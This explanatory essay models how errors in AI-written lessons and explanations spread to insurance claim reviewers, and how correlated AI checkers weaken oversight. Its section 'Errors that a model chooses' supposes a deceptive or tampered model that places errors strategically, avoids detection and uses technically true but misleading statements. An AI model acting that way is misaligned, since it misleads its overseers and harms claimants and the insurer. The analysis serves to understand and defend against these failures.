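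Feedback also limits the errors caused by wrong lessons. Suppose nobody checks the lessons in advance, but the reviewer learns the outcomes of the first ten claims under each one. A wrong lesson will have spoiled about five of those ten verdicts, which is easy to notice. If she then drops it, it spoils five verdicts instead of 25, and the average falls to 10. Adding advance checks lowers the average to 2. Learning that one claim's explanation was wrong doesn't help with the next claim if the errors are independent.

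Without checking or correction, then, an error does the same average damage in instruction as in justifying single decisions, and carries a greater risk of a very bad result. Instruction tolerates errors better only because people can check lessons in advance and correct them from experience. In most fields, later research or real-world results expose mistakes that an experiment missed, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research on making advanced AI safe can't count on this kind of correction.

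### How realistic the numbers are

A 10 per cent error rate is high for some material. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM model and flagged five for factual errors, or about 0.14 per cent. At that rate, the calculation would give less than one spoiled verdict on average. But the count excludes any errors the tutors missed, and school mathematics is easier to check than insurance.

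The assumed q of 0.5 may also be too high. The fact-checkers who read ChatGPT's wrong verdicts and explanations scored 14 percentage points below people without help. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deliberately deceptive explanations of news headlines also lowered accuracy by 14 points. If q is 0.14, the average falls to 14 spoiled verdicts, with a standard deviation of about 4 for separate explanations and 10 for lessons.

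The 80 per cent detection rate is probably the most optimistic assumption. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), teachers could tell planted errors in an AI's ratings from sound ratings only moderately well, and learners in the statistics course reported about 15 per cent of their chatbot's errors. At a detection rate of 15 per cent, checking lowers the average only from 50 to 42.5, and the chance that a wrong lesson survives is 83 per cent.

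### Errors that occur together

The standard deviation for separate explanations is small only if their errors are independent, which is doubtful if one model writes them all. Suppose the model has 20 stock reasons, uses each for 50 claims, and each reason is either always right or always wrong. The explanations then have the same standard deviation as the lessons, 34. They are also still harder to check than the lessons, unless someone notices that the reasons repeat.

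Lessons have a similar problem when several people or AI systems check them. If two checkers each miss 20 per cent of the wrong lessons, independently of each other, both miss only 4 per cent. If they miss the same lessons, the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for cases in between:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

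Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. When the researchers had pairs of language models judge the same claims, the models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.25. With that value, 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 8 per cent of wrong lessons get past both checkers, twice as many as if the misses were independent. The average number of spoiled verdicts then rises from 2 to 4.

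Using a different developer's model as the second checker may not help much. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the pairs still jointly accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. Both *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which makes a second model's agreement weaker evidence. More capable models also make fewer mistakes, so the total may still fall.

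Staff can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They could ask both checkers whether fraud is more common in the first month of a policy, and separately whether it is not. A checker that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so if both checkers do this, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues give an example with 100 such pairs of statements, where two models both accept the false statement in ten pairs. In six of the ten, they also accept the true one, which exposes the error. In the other four, they reject the true one, so their answers are consistent and no consistency test can reveal the error.

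### Ten reviewers with the same lessons

Now suppose ten reviewers each judge 1,000 claims. The average is 500 spoiled verdicts however they learn, but the standard deviation is about 22 with independent explanations, 107 if each reviewer has a separate set of lessons, and 336 if all ten share one set. Adding reviewers therefore doesn't average out a wrong lesson that they have all learned. With a shared set, however, the same 20 checks now protect 10,000 verdicts.

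Shared lessons also make second opinions less useful. If two reviewers judge the same claim from independent rationales, errors spoil both verdicts in 0.05² of cases, or 2.5 in 1,000. If the reviewers learned from the same lesson, an error in it spoils both verdicts in 0.1 × 0.5² of cases, or 25 in 1,000. The rate would be the same if both read the same on-screen explanation, so a second opinion works best when the second reviewer hasn't seen the AI's reasons.

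Some evidence suggests that people who use similar AI systems don't always take on the systems' errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that three leading language models made very similar errors on 568 forecasting questions, with an average correlation of 0.77. Yet after ChatGPT came out, forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus did not detectably move towards the models' views beyond what movement towards the truth would explain. The study could easily have missed a small effect, and these forecasters had little reason to copy the models, which were much less accurate than they were.

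Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, likewise doubt that the same people are more likely to be shut out everywhere when every organisation uses one algorithm. Their argument concerns decisions by algorithms rather than trained staff, but it is a reminder that sharing a source does not raise the average error rate. The insurer still has to decide how much risk of an occasional disaster it will accept.

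### Experts and fading lessons

Experts can often recognise a bad rationale. If a wrong rationale makes an expert's verdict wrong only 10 per cent of the time, the average falls to 10, and the standard deviation for lessons is about 7 instead of 34. But experts may also ignore good rationales. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which experts tended to discount even advice that was better than their own judgement, while novices tended to follow bad advice.

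To include the benefits, let r be the probability that a right rationale corrects a verdict that would otherwise be wrong. The average net gain is N × [(1 − p) × r − p × q]. For a novice with r = 0.1 and q = 0.5, that is 90 − 50 = 40 verdicts. For an expert with r = 0.02 and q = 0.1, both the benefit and the harm are smaller, and the net gain is 18 − 10 = 8 verdicts.

Expertise doesn't always reduce the danger steadily. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer that came with a short explanation. People who knew the answer could check it themselves. A reviewer who has just finished training may well be in the unsure group.

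Lessons also lose influence over time. If a wrong lesson's chance of spoiling a verdict starts at 0.5 and halves every ten cases, it spoils about 7 of its 50 verdicts instead of 25, and the average falls from 50 to about 14. Right lessons fade too, so fading improves the balance only if people forget the wrong ones faster, perhaps because experience contradicts them.

A wrong pattern can outlast the AI's help even when nobody intended to teach it. Vicente and Matute showed this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), and in a later experiment they measured it against people who had never had help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes how 243 online participants sorted made-up tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. A simulated AI was always wrong about samples with 60 per cent dark cells and right about all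 the others. These are the error rates on the samples it got wrong:

| | First 60 samples, AI on for the assisted groups | Next 25 samples, AI off for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI help, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI help, warning that AI can be wrong | 32% | 15% |
| No AI help | 4% | 6% |

People without a warning still made significantly more errors than the group that had never had the AI. The group with a warning did not, but the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other. The test followed immediately, so it can't show what would remain after a month, and the AI gave labels without reasons. Even so, the result shows that help with single decisions can also teach people something false, an effect the calculation leaves out.

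### Errors that a model chooses

The calculation so far assumes that errors are accidental. A model that was trying to mislead its overseers, or had been tampered with, could choose where to be wrong. Suppose one lesson governs 500 of the 1,000 claims and the other 19 share the rest. If errors are random, the average is still 50 spoiled verdicts. If the model deliberately gets only the large lesson wrong, it spoils 250 verdicts, five times as many, at half the assumed error rate.

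A model could do something similar with separate explanations by misleading the reviewer about only the ten largest claims. Its error rate would stay at 1 per cent, which looks excellent when all verdicts count equally, but most of the money would be at risk.

A few errors near the start of a chain of reasoning can also do disproportionate damage. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* gives the example of a learner whose answers about prime numbers build on one another. A single error about whether 1 is prime makes the final answer wrong, and the learner has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of noticing the error. In an insurer's course, a false definition of the "report date" could similarly make every later lesson that compares dates wrong.

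Checking works less well against errors selected to escape notice, so a detection rate measured on accidental mistakes doesn't apply to them. If the model can exploit a blind spot in the checking, the chance that a wrong lesson survives could be close to 100 per cent instead of 33. Testing lessons against old claims with known outcomes is harder to evade than reading them for plausibility, provided the model had no part in choosing the claims.

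*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which people and language models tried to persuade others, sometimes of wrong answers. The persuader used misleading but technically true statements without any outright false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. When the persuader was deceptive, a fact-checker would therefore usually have had a false statement to catch. But a model that predicted its statements would be checked might use only misleading statements that were technically true.

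### The best improvement an explanation could allow

The calculation counts what people do with rationales. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose starting with what an ideal decision-maker could do. This decision-maker knows how often every combination of evidence and outcome occurs, and always takes the action with the best expected score. The value of a piece of information is the decision-maker's average score with it minus the best average score without it.

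Suppose 20 of 100 claims are fraudulent, and a reviewer scores one point for each correct decision to investigate or pay. Someone who ignores the files does best by paying every claim, which scores 80. In 20 of the files, the plumber's invoice has the wrong date, and 15 of these claims are fraudulent. An ideal reader investigates those 20 and pays the other 80, which scores 15 + 75 = 90. Real reviewers, who often overlook the dates, score 84 without explanations and 87 with explanations that point the dates out. Guo and colleagues would calculate three values:

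- The theoretic value is 90 − 80 = 10, the most that anyone could gain from using the files well.
- The human-complementary value is 90 − 84 = 6, the part of this that reviewers' own decisions don't yet capture.
- The behavioural value is 87 − 84 = 3, the improvement that the explanations actually cause.

The explanations achieve half of the remaining possible improvement. They would have added nothing for the ideal reader, who had already seen the dates. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation computed only from the case and the model's prediction. At the other extreme, an explanation would be useless to a reader like the alien who sorted texts. Explanations help readers in between, and a lesson can give a beginner the knowledge to use them.

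For this reason, Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld's view that an explanation must let people verify the answer. A remark that the model is unreliable on certain claims can prompt a reviewer to use her own knowledge, even though it doesn't verify anything.

They applied the measure to two earlier studies. For Bansal and colleagues' beer and book reviews, most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using in their own decisions, so the lack of benefit was predictable. For fake hotel reviews, people had much more to gain, and highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by about 10 points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with which words were highlighted.

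The best-case measure doesn't capture the harm from wrong rationales, because an ideal reader knows how far to trust them and loses nothing by seeing them. The behavioural value, however, can be negative. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that even an informative AI signal can make decisions worse if people treat it as independent of what they already know. For example, a reviewer might count an investigator's opinion twice.

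These values are also averages, so the 1,000 unchecked explanations and the 20 unchecked lessons would appear equally harmful. To capture the difference, the insurer would have to score the whole batch of claims, for example by giving it one point if fewer than 100 verdicts are spoiled and none otherwise. Explanations with independent errors would then score almost 1 on average, and the lessons about 0.91.

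The measure could still help the insurer choose what to explain and what to teach. A companion paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), calculates the value of information that people aren't yet using, both across all cases and for a single case. Staff could write lessons about the information with the highest value across all claims, such as invoice dates, and reserve on-screen explanations for details that matter in only a few.
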